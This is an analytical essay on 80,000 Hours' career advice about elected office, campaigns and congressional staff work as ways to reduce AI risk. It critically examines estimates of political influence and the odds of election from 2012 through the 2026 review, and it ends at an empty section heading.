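# 80,000 Hours' career advice on party politics and elected office for reducing AI risk

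## Estimates of a politician's influence, 2012 to 2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011, shortly before graduating from Oxford, and named it after the number of working hours in a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It has ranked advanced AI as the top problem since 2016, and the strategy it published in May makes advanced AI the focus of the whole organisation (80,000 Hours, 2026).

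Each 80,000 Hours career review assesses one path and gives its pros and cons, facts on fit and a recommendation. The leading paths are ranked roughly by expected impact. Expected value is the sum of the sizes of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 10 lives saved. Personal fit is how well a particular person is likely to do in a job compared with others who do it, and 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* multiplies the path's average impact by it.

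By this reasoning, a career in which most people fail can still be a good bet if the rare successes are large enough, and elected office is an obvious candidate. Between 2012 and 2015, 80,000 Hours published one short career review and three attempts to estimate a politician's influence, well before its *Congressional staffing* and the 2026 review *US electoral politics*.

### The chance of becoming an MP or prime minister

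In *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012), Carl Shulman, then 80,000 Hours' director of careers research, dealt only with the odds of success. He estimated a person's chances from the success rate of similar people, known as the reference class, and narrowed that group in steps. A random Briton has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of sitting in the House of Commons at some point. The chance is around 1 in 500 for an Oxford graduate, and about 1 in 108 for a British graduate of Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), which had some 35 alumni in the 2010 Commons.

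Most of these people never stand for office, so Shulman looked for a group that had already shown ambition and skill. He chose past presidents of the Oxford University Student Union and of the Oxford Union, a debating society, took eleven from each list starting in 1974, and searched for them on Google. Of the 22, ten went into politics in some form and four became MPs: John Grogan, Matthew Taylor, Colin Moynihan and Damian Green. By his count, he could not trace four others, and he assumed that half of those had tried for office and failed. Four successes in about twelve attempts is a success rate of 1 in 3.

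This sample is too small to give a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval around 4 out of 12 runs from about 14% to 61%, and the rate depends heavily on who counts as having tried. Shulman's notes mention only six of the 22 as standing for Parliament, which would make the rate 4 in 6, while counting everyone would make it 4 in 22. Luck also affects the results in such a small group. Taylor, for example, won his seat after the MP he worked for died.

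None of the 22 became prime minister, so Shulman reached the figure of 1 in 300 another way. He noted that nine of the thirteen prime ministers since 1940 had gone to Oxford, and that prime ministers turn over two to three times as fast as MPs. From this he guessed that a former student president who was already an MP might have as much as a 1 in 100 chance of becoming prime minister. Multiplying that by the 1 in 3 chance of becoming an MP gives 1 in 300 for a president still at Oxford, though he allowed that it might be 1 in 500. These are upper bounds for a tiny group of students. He also didn't settle how much the influence would be worth, since a case for politics would have to explain how to use it and how far the opportunities extend.

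### Christiano's estimate in pounds

Paul Christiano's *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* (2014) expresses that influence as the amount of public spending an Oxford PPE graduate could expect to direct. This made politics comparable with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. 80,000 Hours emphasised earning to give heavily in its early years, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*.

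| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Counts: about 5% of MPs, 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet |
| One able, committed graduate's share of that | 1/50 | A class of about 200 British students, and conversations about how many want a political career |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
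| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |
| UK public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Data |
| Discount for unusual goals | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Discount for specific goals | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |

The four fractions above the budget multiply to 1/4,800, which gives £150 million of the £720 billion. The two discounts together come to between 1/20 and 1/2, which reduces this to between £7.5 million and £75 million. These totals cover a whole career, because Christiano matched one year of government spending with one year's graduates.

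Of the estimate's inputs, only the budget is a plain fact. The 1/6 figure is based on real counts, but it also depends on how much weight ministers get relative to backbenchers. Using the 5% figure for MPs alone lowers the £150 million to £45 million, and using 25% raises it to £225 million. The 1/50 figure uses the recorded class size and an estimate of the number of serious rivals based on conversations with students, who suggested that between a fifth and a third of the class wanted a career in politics.

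The 1/8 is even less certain. Christiano's summary credits it to a survey of the political science literature, but he later writes that brief searches found no credible work directly on the question, and that he drew on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. He reached 1/8 by halving three times, giving half of all influence to the electorate, half of the influence within party politics to MPs and people on the same career track, and half of the influence on policy-making to party politics, with the rest going to officials, regulators and international bodies. The final factor of 1/2, for how far policy controls what departments actually spend, is based on intuition. Using a third at each of these four steps, which is no less defensible, would have reduced the £150 million to about £30 million.

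Christiano acknowledged most of this. He put the error at an order of magnitude or more. He said he had chosen conservative figures throughout, but also that he expected further research to lower the result. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the second seems safer to rely on because nobody had measured many of the inputs.

For a reader who wants to reduce AI risk, the discounts matter more than the headline estimate. The first accounts for having to bargain with politicians who do not share the goal. For the lower value of this discount, Christiano halved the estimate to account for current colleagues and halved it again for successors, who may undo the work. The second reflects how slowly much political influence acts, through precedent and shifts in what people consider normal. Such influence helps someone who wants "more evidence in policy" but does little for someone who wants one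 particular thing. Preventing an AI catastrophe was an unusual goal for a politician in 2014 and is a fairly specific one, so the relevant figure is near £7.5 million. If enough colleagues came to share the concern, the first discount would disappear and the figure would rise to £30 million.

Christiano observed, however, that a politician with a relatively immediate goal may have much less power to achieve it. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours considers it likely that AI will be able to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, and potentially much sooner. A student who graduated at 21 in 2014 would be 47 in 2040, slightly younger than the average MP in Shulman's data.

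Pounds are also an awkward measure of influence over AI, since much of what a government can do about AI is regulation. Christiano thought similar reasoning would apply to regulatory power, but that someone would first have to estimate the total effect of regulation, which he expected to be much harder. The estimate also doesn't subtract the good that the diverted money would have done anyway. In his example, a politician who triples the value of some spending has added only two thirds of its new value.

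The result depends heavily on the person. Christiano repeated the calculation for all Oxford and Cambridge graduates, dividing a third of political influence among 8,000 graduates a year, and got £93,750 to £937,500. He then guessed that intending to enter politics would raise this at least tenfold, which gave £1–10 million for a student not studying PPE.

### The odds of reaching Congress

80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) estimated the odds in the United States. Congress has 535 seats for 320 million people, so about 1 American in 600,000 is a member at any moment. The odds are far better for former congressional staffers, who worked for members, committees or party leaders. Of the 535 members, 102 had once been staffers. Using a figure of 15,000 politically oriented staffers at any time and assuming that each stays five years, 80,000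 Hours estimated that there are roughly 100,000 current and former staffers aged 40 to 75. About 1 in 1,000 of them is in Congress. Members serve 12 years on average, so the seats turn over about three times during those 35 years, which raises a staffer's chance of getting in at some point to 1 in 330.

Most staffers do not want to become members. 80,000 Hours knew of no good data on how many do, so it guessed 1 in 8. Assuming that nobody else ever gets elected, it estimated the odds of election for those who aspire to it at about 1 in 40. The same method gave odds of 1 in 375 for all Harvard Law School graduates. Contacts estimated that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 of these graduates would seriously consider running, which puts the odds for that group at 1 in 8 to 1 in 12.

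The difference between the staffers' and the Harvard lawyers' odds comes almost entirely from the share of each group that wants a seat. Before adjusting for that share, the two groups have almost the same chance. If 1 in 8 of the lawyers wanted a seat, their odds would be about 1 in 47, slightly worse than the staffers'. If only 1 in 40 staffers wanted one, their odds would be about 1 in 8. The odds for declared aspirants also look better than they are, because a lawyer who had no thought of politics at 25 but wins a seat at 45 counts among the successes but not among the aspirants.

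Some of the other inputs can be checked. Furnas and LaPira, in *Congressional Brain Drain*, surveyed nearly 800 staffers in 2017 and 2019 and found an average tenure of 3.1 years. If completed stints are that short, many more people have held the job than 80,000 Hours assumed, and the 1 in 330 becomes roughly 1 in 550. The number of successes is also uncertain. Roll Call's *Aides Aiming for Pins* (2014) counted 76 members of the previous Congress who had been paid aides, excluding former interns. With both changes, the odds are about 1 in 740 for any former staffer and 1 in 90 for an aspirant, though the second figure still relies on the guess of 1 in 8. Lester (2024), in *Former congressional staffers to return as representatives*, listed 14 who would take seats in January 2025, or seven a year. On the 2015 assumptions, 3,000 staffers would leave annually, which makes the odds about 1 in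 430, or nearer 1 in 700 with the shorter tenure. The original figure was therefore probably optimistic by a factor of about two.

Even a correct success rate for a group does not show how much joining it improves a person's chances. 80,000 Hours conceded that it could not separate the effect of what staffers learn in Washington from that of already being obsessed with politics and able to win a very competitive job. Roll Call had likewise noted that people who dream of a seat in Congress gravitate to jobs with members. It also counted thirty former aides running that year whose campaigns looked hopeless.

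For lawyers there is better evidence that the route itself helps. Bonica (2020), in *Why Are There So Many Lawyers in Congress?*, compared thousands of congressional candidates and found that lawyers who run win at twice the rate of other candidates. Voters do not favour them, but they raise more money early on, much of it from other lawyers, a professional network that a law degree does supply. Salon (2016) reported earlier figures from Bonica in which lawyers raised an average of $96,098 in the first months of a campaign, compared with $44,012 for non-lawyers and $145,726 for graduates of elite law schools.

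Some of the advantage probably predates law school, though. *Fortunate Sons* (Feigenbaum, Hall and colleagues, 2026) linked members of Congress born between 1830 and 1950 to census records and calculated that members share roughly half of their socioeconomic advantage with their brothers. That advantage is measured by wealth, schooling and occupation, not by success in elections. Still, a Harvard law student from an ordinary family has some reason to think the school's average overstates their own chances. 80,000 Hours suspected that a few graduates of such schools have a very high chance and the majority almost none.

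### What a seat is worth

80,000 Hours estimated the value of a seat in Congress by dividing the $4 trillion annual federal budget equally among the members, or about $7.5 billion each. If members' opinions can redirect only 10% of the budget, each member can shift $750 million a year, and a 1 in 100 chance of having that influence is worth $7.5 million a year in expectation.

This figure is for each year in office. Over an average tenure of 12 years it would be $90 million, and Christiano's discounts for unusual and specific goals, which the American calculation leaves out, would reduce that to between $4.5 million and $45 million. His British range was similar, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on guesses. The 10% is an assumption with no source, and 80,000 Hours listed "how much, if anything, elected officials can actually achieve" among its key uncertainties. The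 estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out lawmaking and oversight, which the organisation thought might double a member's influence.

Another weakness is that the estimate divides influence equally among politicians. Christiano argued that each politician can be credited with at least a proportional share of political influence, even if it is unclear how that influence works. This must be roughly right on average, because the shares add up to the total, but it may be wrong for any one member. Christiano also said that the highest-ranking politicians seem to have disproportionate influence over British spending. If Congress is similar, the typical member has less influence than the average. The average is a fair estimate for a newcomer only if they are as likely as anyone else to rise, and an unusual cause is unlikely to help them do so.

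The difference a candidate makes by winning also depends on who would otherwise hold the seat. If the runner-up belongs to the same party, the two would cast most of their votes the same way. The difference between them may be close to nothing on most of the budget, but could be large on a neglected subject. Neither calculation measures this difference. 80,000 Hours now makes little use of such explicit estimates, because it thinks model error and missing factors can make them overoptimistic, and relies more on rules of thumb.

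### The "Party politics" review

Benjamin Todd (2014) drew on Christiano's estimate for *Party politics*, the career review that 80,000 Hours published that August. He recommended the path to readers who were highly able, could tolerate being in the public eye and might develop a strong interest in politics. He advised them to learn more and test themselves in small ways, through student politics or an internship with an MP. For someone well suited, he wrote, the path "may be the best way for you to have a social impact". Todd labelled the review exploratory and wrote mainly about Britain. He had done no research on the American system, though he suspected that it too was highly promising. 80,000 Hours now lists the review as "Party politics in the UK", among older reviews that it describes as a little out of date.

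Todd extended the case to Oxford and Cambridge graduates generally and to people with past success in politics. The estimates supported this less strongly, since Christiano's figure for the wider group was several times lower and included a tenfold adjustment that was a guess. Todd also argued that the high risk of failure puts off people with selfish motives, which would leave more room for altruists. But he called the path very competitive in the same review, and Shulman had described fiercely contested elections among students who were years away from real power.

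Todd's warnings have held up better. Early years in politics may build career capital (skills, contacts and reputation that help a person have more influence later) that is useful only in politics and policy, so a person whose political career fails, which Todd thought likely, will have fewer options. A year later, 80,000 Hours was less pessimistic about the United States, pointing out that law school, congressional work and state legislatures are decent options even for people who never reach Congress. The difference may come from the two political systems, since Todd's impression was that Americans more often establish themselves in another field before running.

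Todd also warned that politics could change people's values, citing the common belief that seeking power corrupts. He expected that pressure to follow the party line and repeated compromises would make it hard for politicians to stick to their original aims. None of the three estimates includes a factor for this value drift, the gradual change of a person's goals towards those of a party or coalition. A graduate who gives up the original aim before reaching the cabinet would direct none of Christiano's £7.5 million towards it.

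## Congressional staff and AI policy jobs, up to 2025

After 2015, 80,000 Hours turned from politicians to their staff. Alex Mann and Richard Batty wrote its career review *Congressional staffing*, first published on 17 May 2018. They spoke to a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of whom had been a staffer, and read several books and a few academic studies. They recommended the path as strongly as Todd had recommended party politics four years earlier. The text mentions a Pentagon AI office that dates from 2022, so it has been updated since, but the salary figures are still from 2013. 80,000 Hours' newsletter *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) still links to it.

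### What staffers do

Most staffers start on the personal staff of a single senator or representative, where they answer constituents' calls and do administrative work for a year or two before moving into legislation. Committee staff spend much more of their time researching, drafting and negotiating bills. Leadership staff work for people such as the Speaker of the House. 80,000 Hours considers committee and leadership jobs the best for impact, though it says it knows little about what leadership staff do. Junior pay is low. In 2013 a legislative assistant in the House earned $48,395 on average, while the director of a House committee's staff earned $167,470.

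The argument that congressional staffers are influential starts from the fact that members can do little of the work themselves. Staffers propose ideas, draft bills, recommend how to vote, choose witnesses for hearings and write the questions. Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that staffers did 95% of the detailed drafting and negotiating. Sara Hagedorn, in a 2015 dissertation that 80,000 Hours quotes, found that even junior staff bring policy ideas to their bosses. Mann and Batty acknowledged that Hagedorn interviewed only staffers, who may overrate their own influence, that she included only personal staff, and that she counted any influence on any policy, however minor.

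The review's examples show how congressional staff can influence policy. Tim Westmoreland, who worked for Representative Henry Waxman, learned of an unusual pneumonia from a government scientist in 1981 and organised the first congressional hearing on AIDS the next year. The Ryan White Act, which funded care for people with HIV, followed in 1990. Julie Chon left finance and volunteered on John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign, where two speechwriters helped her find her first job in Democratic politics. She joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee after the Democrats won the Senate in 2006. She later brought in outside experts who argued for regulating derivatives, and this regulation became an important part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

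Both stories show that staffers can get a neglected risk onto the agenda early, and that a law may take eight years to follow. They come from people who succeeded, so they can't show how often staffers have this much effect. Chon's career also depended on elections twice, first for her contacts and then for a vacancy on the committee.

### Shifting agency budgets

Mann and Batty's main evidence for how much influence staffers have came from interviews. Government employees told them of several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee, which decides agencies' spending, raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior official thought that an extra $100 million for excellent government programmes was worth about as much as moving $50 million to similarly promising programmes outside government. From this, 80,000 Hours concluded that a staffer on a relevant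 committee may be able to do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes in the area. It guessed that this was more than the $10–20 million a year that a foundation's programme officer could influence, and the roughly $10 million a year that the most successful quantitative traders earn.

This comparison sets a single event against annual amounts. If a staffer manages one $100 million shift in five years, the length of stay that 80,000 Hours assumed in 2015, the shift is worth $10 million a year at the official's rate. That only matches the best traders and the bottom of the range for programme officers. With the average tenure of 3.1 years that Furnas and LaPira found, it is worth about $16 million a year. Both figures give the staffer full credit for a decision that the committee's members had to approve, and neither subtracts what the money would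 have done elsewhere in the budget. The interviews also did not establish what share of appropriations staff ever manage such a shift.

The amounts are still large enough to make staff work a serious alternative to holding a seat. 80,000 Hours assumed that a member could redirect $750 million a year. At the 1 in 40 odds it gave aspiring staffers, that comes to about $19 million for each year in office, or a little over $9 million at the official's rate. The two totals are similar, but the member's depends on an assumed 10%, while the staffer's is based on what people say they saw happen. The review also mentions that a staffer can run for office later.

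Money is also a narrow measure of a staffer's impact. Authorizing committees oversee agencies and write the laws that govern them. Their staff have less say over budgets but can direct what an agency does. That may matter more for AI risk, since a requirement to test dangerous systems need not cost the government much.

### Do lobbyists' results show that staffers have influence?

Mann and Batty also pointed to the success of "revolving door" lobbyists, who used to work in government. They cited Frank Baumgartner and colleagues' study of policy disputes in Washington, in which the side with more of these lobbyists won 63% of the time. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen had found that when a senator leaves office, lobbyists who once worked for that senator lose 24% of their revenue on average, or about $182,000 a year. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if former staffers are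 influential because of their relationships with legislators, current staffers should have at least as much influence.

The 63% figure is weak evidence, because a side with no advantage would win about half the time, and clients who can afford well-connected lobbyists probably have other advantages. The revenue study is better evidence, because the lobbyist's income drops suddenly when the senator leaves office, while the lobbyist's skill and experience stay the same. Clients were evidently paying partly for the connection, but about three quarters of the revenue remained, so most of what they paid for did not depend on that senator. Revenue also measures what clients believe access is worth, and they may be wrong about what it gets them.

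Another difficulty is that a lobbyist and a staffer use their relationship with a member of Congress differently. The lobbyist chooses clients and brings the member information, and often the prospect of political support. The staffer sees the member far more often but works for them, and has to spend much of that time on the member's priorities. Regular access probably gives a staffer real influence over details and over subjects on which the member has no firm view, which in 2018 would have included most questions about advanced AI. It is much less likely to change a position the member already holds.

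The revenue study found substantial losses for lobbyists connected to members of the most powerful committees (Finance and Appropriations in the Senate, Ways and Means in the House), but no statistically detectable loss for those connected to other members. The review reports this result only in a footnote. The evidence supports 80,000 Hours' advice to work for a powerful member or committee, but gives little reason to think that an ordinary personal office offers much influence.

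Mann and Batty thought the executive branch has more high-impact positions than Congress at the most senior levels, so people should probably aim for those in the long run. They saw Congress as a good place to start for someone with only an undergraduate degree, since agencies value people who know how to get things done there.

### AI policy advice before 2022

In 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), Niel Bowerman applied similar reasoning to AI. His sources included three senior government officials and three congressional staffers. He expected political appointees, whom a president or agency head selects, to have the most influence over US policy on advanced AI, followed by members of the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service.

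In one argument, Bowerman again divided up the budget. Sharing $1.7 trillion of discretionary spending (the 2022 figure, used in the revised version) among about 4,000 political appointees gives $425 million each. He warned that this counts the same money several times, because appointees, their subordinates and everyone further down cannot all control it. Members of Congress vote on that money too, so treating his figure and the 2015 estimate for a seat as separate amounts of influence would also count the same money twice.

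His more useful reason for preferring appointed experts to politicians was that elected officials have to be generalists, so they depend on specialists in government to shape their priorities as well as carry them out. Someone who knows a great deal about AI may therefore use that knowledge better as an adviser than as a member of Congress who also has to deal with farm subsidies and veterans' hospitals. But the member decides whom to listen to, and an adviser whose boss loses interest can do very little.

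Bowerman listed seven routes into the field. An internship or job in Congress was fifth, after AI companies, government fellowships, postgraduate study and think tanks, and running for office was not included. The odds of election appeared only in a footnote, as a sign that graduates of elite universities have good chances of reaching influential positions generally. He advised readers to think carefully before declaring a party allegiance. He also expected the typical person in AI policy to have little impact, because having more would require being in the right part of government at the right time and knowing what to do. 80,000 Hours kept this advice when it revised the article in July 2023.

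In November 2021, Benjamin Todd posted a shorter review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. Its examples of top AI policy jobs included an influential position in party politics, "especially as an advisor" on emerging technology. It suggested starting as a congressional staffer and listed joining a campaign among the entry-level jobs that provide experience and contacts. Todd had recommended politics in 2014 as a way to become an MP or minister, but the 2021 review favoured advising politicians.

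### Carrick Flynn's campaign and the case against seeking office

Six months later, in May 2022, Carrick Flynn, a candidate from the same circles, ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's sixth congressional district, with preventing pandemics as his main cause. He had done research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, helped make his campaign one of the best-funded primary campaigns in US history. Flynn lost, with about half as many votes as the winner.

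Flynn's supporters had made an expected-value argument for his campaign. The Biden administration had proposed a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, but Congress had funded almost none of it, and no member had made it a central cause. They thought that even a chance below 1% that Flynn would get the plan passed could justify the campaign, given the lives and money at stake.

A critic on the EA Forum replied that supporters had not worked out why the plan was stuck. Democrats already held the House but had not passed their own president's proposal. The most likely obstacle was the Senate, where a minority can block most bills and representatives have no vote. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House that autumn, and they did, so Flynn would have begun in the minority. Of the 101 new representatives in the last completed Congress, only 14 had been the main sponsor of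 a bill that passed.

These points weaken the case for that plan more than the case for holding a seat. The average member serves much longer than two years, so two years in the minority need not determine the value of a career. Sponsorship also leaves out much of what members do, including amending other people's bills in committee, which some of Flynn's supporters had expected him to do. But those supporters needed to show how one new member would raise the plan's chances, and nobody has tried to estimate that probability. A very large benefit doesn't make up for the missing estimate.

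The critic's broader objection was to effective altruists seeking power as a movement. Only about 3% of them identified as right-wing, and almost all lived in districts that only a Democrat could win. The critic argued that electing them would in practice turn the movement into a faction of the Democratic Party. It would then be harder for the movement to recruit or work with Republicans, and everyone who opposed one of its candidates would have a reason to attack it. The critic preferred persuading politicians already in office, as a way to "pull the rope sideways", or work on questions outside the main party conflict, where few people resist.

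One reply was that the argument applies to the United States, and that the case for seeking office directly may be much stronger in some other countries. This is plausible where proportional representation lets a small party win seats without joining a large coalition. The critic objected to a movement that funds many candidates, but not to individuals who run or people who work on campaigns. The critic also complained that nobody in the debate had suggested joining a congressional staff, which 80,000 Hours had been recommending for four years.

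80,000 Hours seems to have taken no public position on the race. It thanks Flynn, among others, for comments on *Working in US AI policy*, but that shows only that he knew the subject. Its later advice includes some of the same cautions about parties, though there is no evidence that his defeat prompted them.

### Governance moves to the top, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention, 80,000 Hours published a much longer review, *AI governance and policy*, by Cody Fenwick. It lists electoral work (running for office or working on campaigns to elect others) among several "other specific forms of career capital". According to the review, campaigns and party politics can teach people about policy, help good lawmakers and shape the debate about AI. They can also polarise opinion on AI, and they limit a person's influence whenever their party is out of power.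 The review adds that readers "could even try to become an elected official", though competition is stiff and a politician would need trustworthy advisers on AI.

This is more than Bowerman had said about elected office, but it includes no estimate of the odds or the benefits. Electoral work is not one of the review's six main categories of work, which are government, research, industry, advocacy, auditing and international coordination.

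In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research to the top of its list of careers. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives reasons that include a large increase in available jobs, governments being more willing to act, and the likelihood that even successful safety research would need policies to ensure that companies use it. None of the reasons concerns elections. Most support having more people who can write and carry out policy, and they would support electoral work only if too few politicians were willing to adopt the policies.

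80,000 Hours pointed to clear efforts by industry to resist policies that would reduce AI risk, and this reason does bear on the dispute over Flynn. Working outside the party conflict is attractive because few people resist, so organised opposition from companies reduces that advantage. That opposition need not divide the parties, however. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure against state AI laws from a budget bill.

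### The November 2025 guide

By late 2025, 80,000 Hours was giving much more specific advice about where to work. *The US AI policy landscape*, first published on 17 November 2025, sets out five heuristics for choosing a job.

- Build career capital first. An intern in Congress will spend much of the time answering phones, but may gain contacts and knowledge that are worth more than an early job with AI in its title.
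- Work backwards from the most important issues. Someone worried about an AI takeover might look for jobs that deal with mandatory safety evaluations, while someone worried about misuse might choose liability law.
- Find institutions with real levers. Some have legal powers, as the Commerce Department's export control bureau has over advanced chips. White House offices cannot pass laws but can steer the agencies.
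- Prepare for policy windows, the short periods when a crisis makes change possible. In the COVID-19 pandemic, officials turned to people who were already biosecurity specialists.
- Consider personal fit, since a poor match often ends in burnout.

The guide gives three rules of thumb for Congress. Senate offices usually matter more than House offices because there are only 100 senators, who serve longer terms, sit on more committees, and can more easily delay a bill single-handedly. Committees usually matter more than personal offices because they rewrite bills and decide which of them proceed. The majority matters more than the minority because it chooses the committee chairs and decides what comes to a vote.

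The preference for committees fits the lobbying evidence from 2018, at least for the most powerful ones. The preference for the Senate is less certain for any one staffer, since Mann and Batty had noted that senators have larger staffs, so each person has a smaller share of the influence. The preference for the majority party is hard to act on, because staffers almost always have to stay with one party, and voters can change which party is in control every two years. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a strong member can outweigh a whole committee, and advises readers to ask current and former staff about the particular office they are considering.

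Congressional jobs also look better if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did) is close. For readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests shorter degrees, fellowships that place people in government quickly, and congressional staff work. Many staff jobs require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer may rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, while a doctorate can take more than six.

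An intern who started when the guide came out would reach such a role between late 2027 and late 2028. The period of important decisions would end between late 2028 and late 2030, leaving them between zero and three years of influence. They would also have to cover many other subjects during that time, and bills on a single topic rarely pass Congress by themselves. The case for this path is stronger for people who already have expertise and can enter at a higher level. 80,000 Hours thinks that some career capital is usually still worth building unless advanced AI is fairly likely by 2027, and that people tend to overestimate how long they need to become useful.

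The guide mentions running for office only in a footnote, alongside journalism and work at international organisations, as something that might suit a reader with an unusual background. It does not apply its reasoning about short timelines to candidates, though someone who won a House seat in November 2026 would take office two months later, sooner than an intern from late 2025 could expect to have much influence.

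## The 2026 case for campaigns and elected office

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours published *US electoral politics*, a career review that recommends running for office and working on campaigns. It makes the recommendation in the same words Todd used for British politics in 2014, but bases it on a "medium-depth investigation". 80,000 Hours argues that election results make a large difference to the most pressing problems, including AI risk, and that one able person can affect those results more than most people think.

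### Why election results matter for AI

80,000 Hours gives two reasons. Individual politicians differ, even within one party, and the majority party decides what a legislature works on.

The main example of an individual who made a difference is Scott Wiener, who represents a safely Democratic San Francisco district in the California Senate. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. 80,000 Hours thinks another Democrat in that seat would probably have worked on other issues and might even have opposed such a bill. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

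The veto supports the claim that Democrats differ over AI, but it also shows that a legislator can get a bill through both chambers and still not change the law. The next year, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, a narrower law on safety disclosures by AI companies. But Wiener is far from typical; the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group at two American universities, named him the most effective state legislator of the 2023–24 session.

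The Republican example is Jay Obernolte, who holds a safe House seat in California and won reelection in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*. He has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. 80,000 Hours says he chairs the House's bipartisan AI Task Force, and that an ordinary Republican would almost certainly not have filled that role. That is plausible, but it only shows that expertise can get a member a role in AI policy. An AI expert may still oppose the rules that 80,000 Hours' readers want, and the review names no policy that Obernolte changed.

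80,000 Hours notes that even the most moderate Democrat in Congress has a more liberal voting record than the most moderate Republican. Narrow winners therefore vote very differently from the opponents they beat. It credits Democratic control with the CHIPS Act, which subsidised semiconductor manufacturing, and Republican control with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of fiscal changes. The CHIPS Act is the weaker example because some Republicans also voted for it.

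The place to work is an open primary in a safe seat, where voters choose between members of the same party, if individuals matter most, and a general election in a swing district if party control does. For AI risk, the argument about individuals is stronger. The party argument is hard to apply because a reader first has to know which party would handle AI better, and charity law prevents 80,000 Hours from recommending one. The voting measure also covers every subject Congress votes on, and the 99 to 1 Senate vote on state AI laws did not divide the parties.

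Bowerman had expected political appointees to have the most influence on AI policy. 80,000 Hours now adds that appointees and civil servants work within limits that elected officials set by controlling budgets, confirming appointments and writing laws. This is a good reason to care about who wins elections, but a weaker reason to seek a House seat, since one of 435 representatives has only a small part in setting those limits.

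### The case for running

80,000 Hours argues that elected office attracts too few able people because the pay is low, the stress and travel are heavy, and many capable people dislike raising money. It adds that those who do run often put their own ambitions first. In recent years fewer than 10% of House members have had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a newcomer with deep technical knowledge might be the only expert of their kind in a legislature. 80,000 Hours also thinks its readers have a good chance of doing better than the person they would replace, because they know more than most people about risks such as advanced AI and engineered pandemics, though it grants that people with other priorities might disagree.

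The 10% figure shows that Congress is short of technical knowledge, but it doesn't show that scientists would win if they ran. Scientists may be rare in Congress because few run, or because those who run tend to lose. Bonica's findings on lawyers' early fundraising suggest that scientists start at some disadvantage.

80,000 Hours says readers could have "a decent chance of winning" because many offices see little competition. Six candidates for the California State Assembly had no primary opponent in 2024, and one of them had none in the general election either. But the Assembly has 80 seats, so more than nine in ten primaries were contested, and a lack of opponents may only mean that potential rivals expected to lose. 80,000 Hours also believes that some incumbents survive because nobody strong has challenged them. A recent example is Mike Thompson, a California Democrat who had sat in the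 House since 1999 and lost to another Democrat, Eric Jones, in November 2026.

Elsewhere in the review, 80,000 Hours warns that "most campaigns lose", and that even an unusually well-run one may well fail. This can be consistent with a "decent" chance of winning, because a person who can choose among many offices and wait for a good opening should do better than the average candidate. But the review gives no odds for any office, so a reader can't tell whether "decent" means 1 in 20 or 1 in 2. It also gives no estimate of expected value, though the organisation had published both kinds of figure by 2015.

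The average House candidate has a low chance of winning. About 290 people entered California's June 2026 primaries for 52 House seats, so fewer than one in five could win, even counting incumbents. 80,000 Hours expects first-time candidates to do best in lower-level elections, such as those for state legislatures, and this seems right.

State office can also matter a lot for AI. Companies often follow the European Union's strict rules everywhere because its market is large. 80,000 Hours thinks California can have a similar effect through its economy and its concentration of AI companies. Wiener wrote both of his AI bills as a state senator. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, got another AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, through the state legislature in June 2025, two and a half years after taking office.

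### What running costs

Running for office takes months or years of full-time work, often without pay. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission gave federal candidates more freedom to pay themselves from campaign funds, but limits remain, and some states ban this in lower-level races. Many candidates choose not to pay themselves, to save money or reassure donors, and live on another job, savings or a spouse's income. Even a campaign for a small office can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Candidates and their families also face public scrutiny. A person usually gets only a few attempts before others stop taking them seriously.

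Saikat Chakrabarti's 2026 campaign for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco is an extreme case. According to 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), he spent more than $8 million and had 16,000 votes in the early count, or about $500 per vote.

Winning also has drawbacks. State legislators earn less than $45,000 on average, and nearly 90% of legislators in 45 states earn less than their state's median salary, though some of these jobs are officially part-time. Fundraising can take hours every day, particularly for members of the House, who are up for election every two years. Officeholders also have to attend events, answer constituents and take positions on subjects far from their own interests. Party leaders and donors may press them to compromise on the issues they ran on.

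80,000 Hours counts low pay both as a drawback and as a reason there is so little competition. That reasoning holds for state legislatures but is weaker for Congress, where members earn $174,000 and open seats attract many candidates.

### The Bores and Wiener races

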